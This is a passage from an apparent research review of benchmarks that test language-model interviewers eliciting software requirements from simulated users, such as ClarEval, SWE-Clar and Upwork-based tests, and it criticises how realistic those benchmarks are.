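| Salon and ski resort interviews | People playing a role | Invented by researchers |
| 101 websites | A language model | Details cut from written descriptions |
| GPT-4o's follow-up questions | Nobody | Real app users, whose interviews were already over |
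| Script support | Real app users | Their own |
| Tasks with missing information | Nobody | Written by researchers |
| Upwork jobs | A language model | Real clients, as extracted from their conversations |

None of these tests checked whether a language model could interview people about something they really wanted and produce a result that suited them. Only the study of script support had people answer questions about their own wants, and a human asked the questions. Those people weren't going to receive any software, and nobody asked them afterwards whether the list of goals was right. LENS worked with real interviews at a company, but it only read the transcripts afterwards.

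Jin and colleagues checked their simulated user against 33 interviews with "real users", and the two agreed fairly well on when to reveal a requirement (Cohen's kappa of 0.73). But these users were probably the same role-playing students as in *LLMREI*, because the two scenarios, the salon and the ski resorts, and the number of interviews for each are the same. The researchers also told the simulated user whether each question was relevant, which made agreement easier. The check measured only the timing of what users reveal, not whether their wants resemble those of a real customer.

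A simulated user has a complete, fixed list of requirements and can state each one. Researchers often create the list by starting with a fully specified task and removing parts of it. *ClarEval* (2026), for example, makes clear programming problems vague by deleting details and constraints or replacing precise terms with loose ones. The agent then has to recover what the researchers removed. A real person who doesn't say how to sort their search results may never have thought about it, in which case the agent has no existing preference to recover.

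The website test favours asking questions over showing drafts. It can't give a model credit for showing two layouts to choose between, and its simulated user can already describe the layout it wants.

Simulated users can also make an interviewer look worse than it is, since a talkative real customer might reveal half the list in answer to "Tell me about your business." Scores from such tests are therefore much more useful for comparing interviewers that face the same simulated user than for predicting how any of them would do with people.

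The Upwork conversations could help make these tests more realistic. When real clients added requirements after their first request, an average of 69% of the additions came in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Some clients also changed requirements along the way. *SWE-Clar* gives its simulated client the final version of every requirement from the start, so an agent can learn before it starts building what the freelancer learned over the whole job. A test could instead use the same records to reveal each requirement when the client first mentioned it, which would measure how well an agent handles requirements that emerge after it has begun to build.
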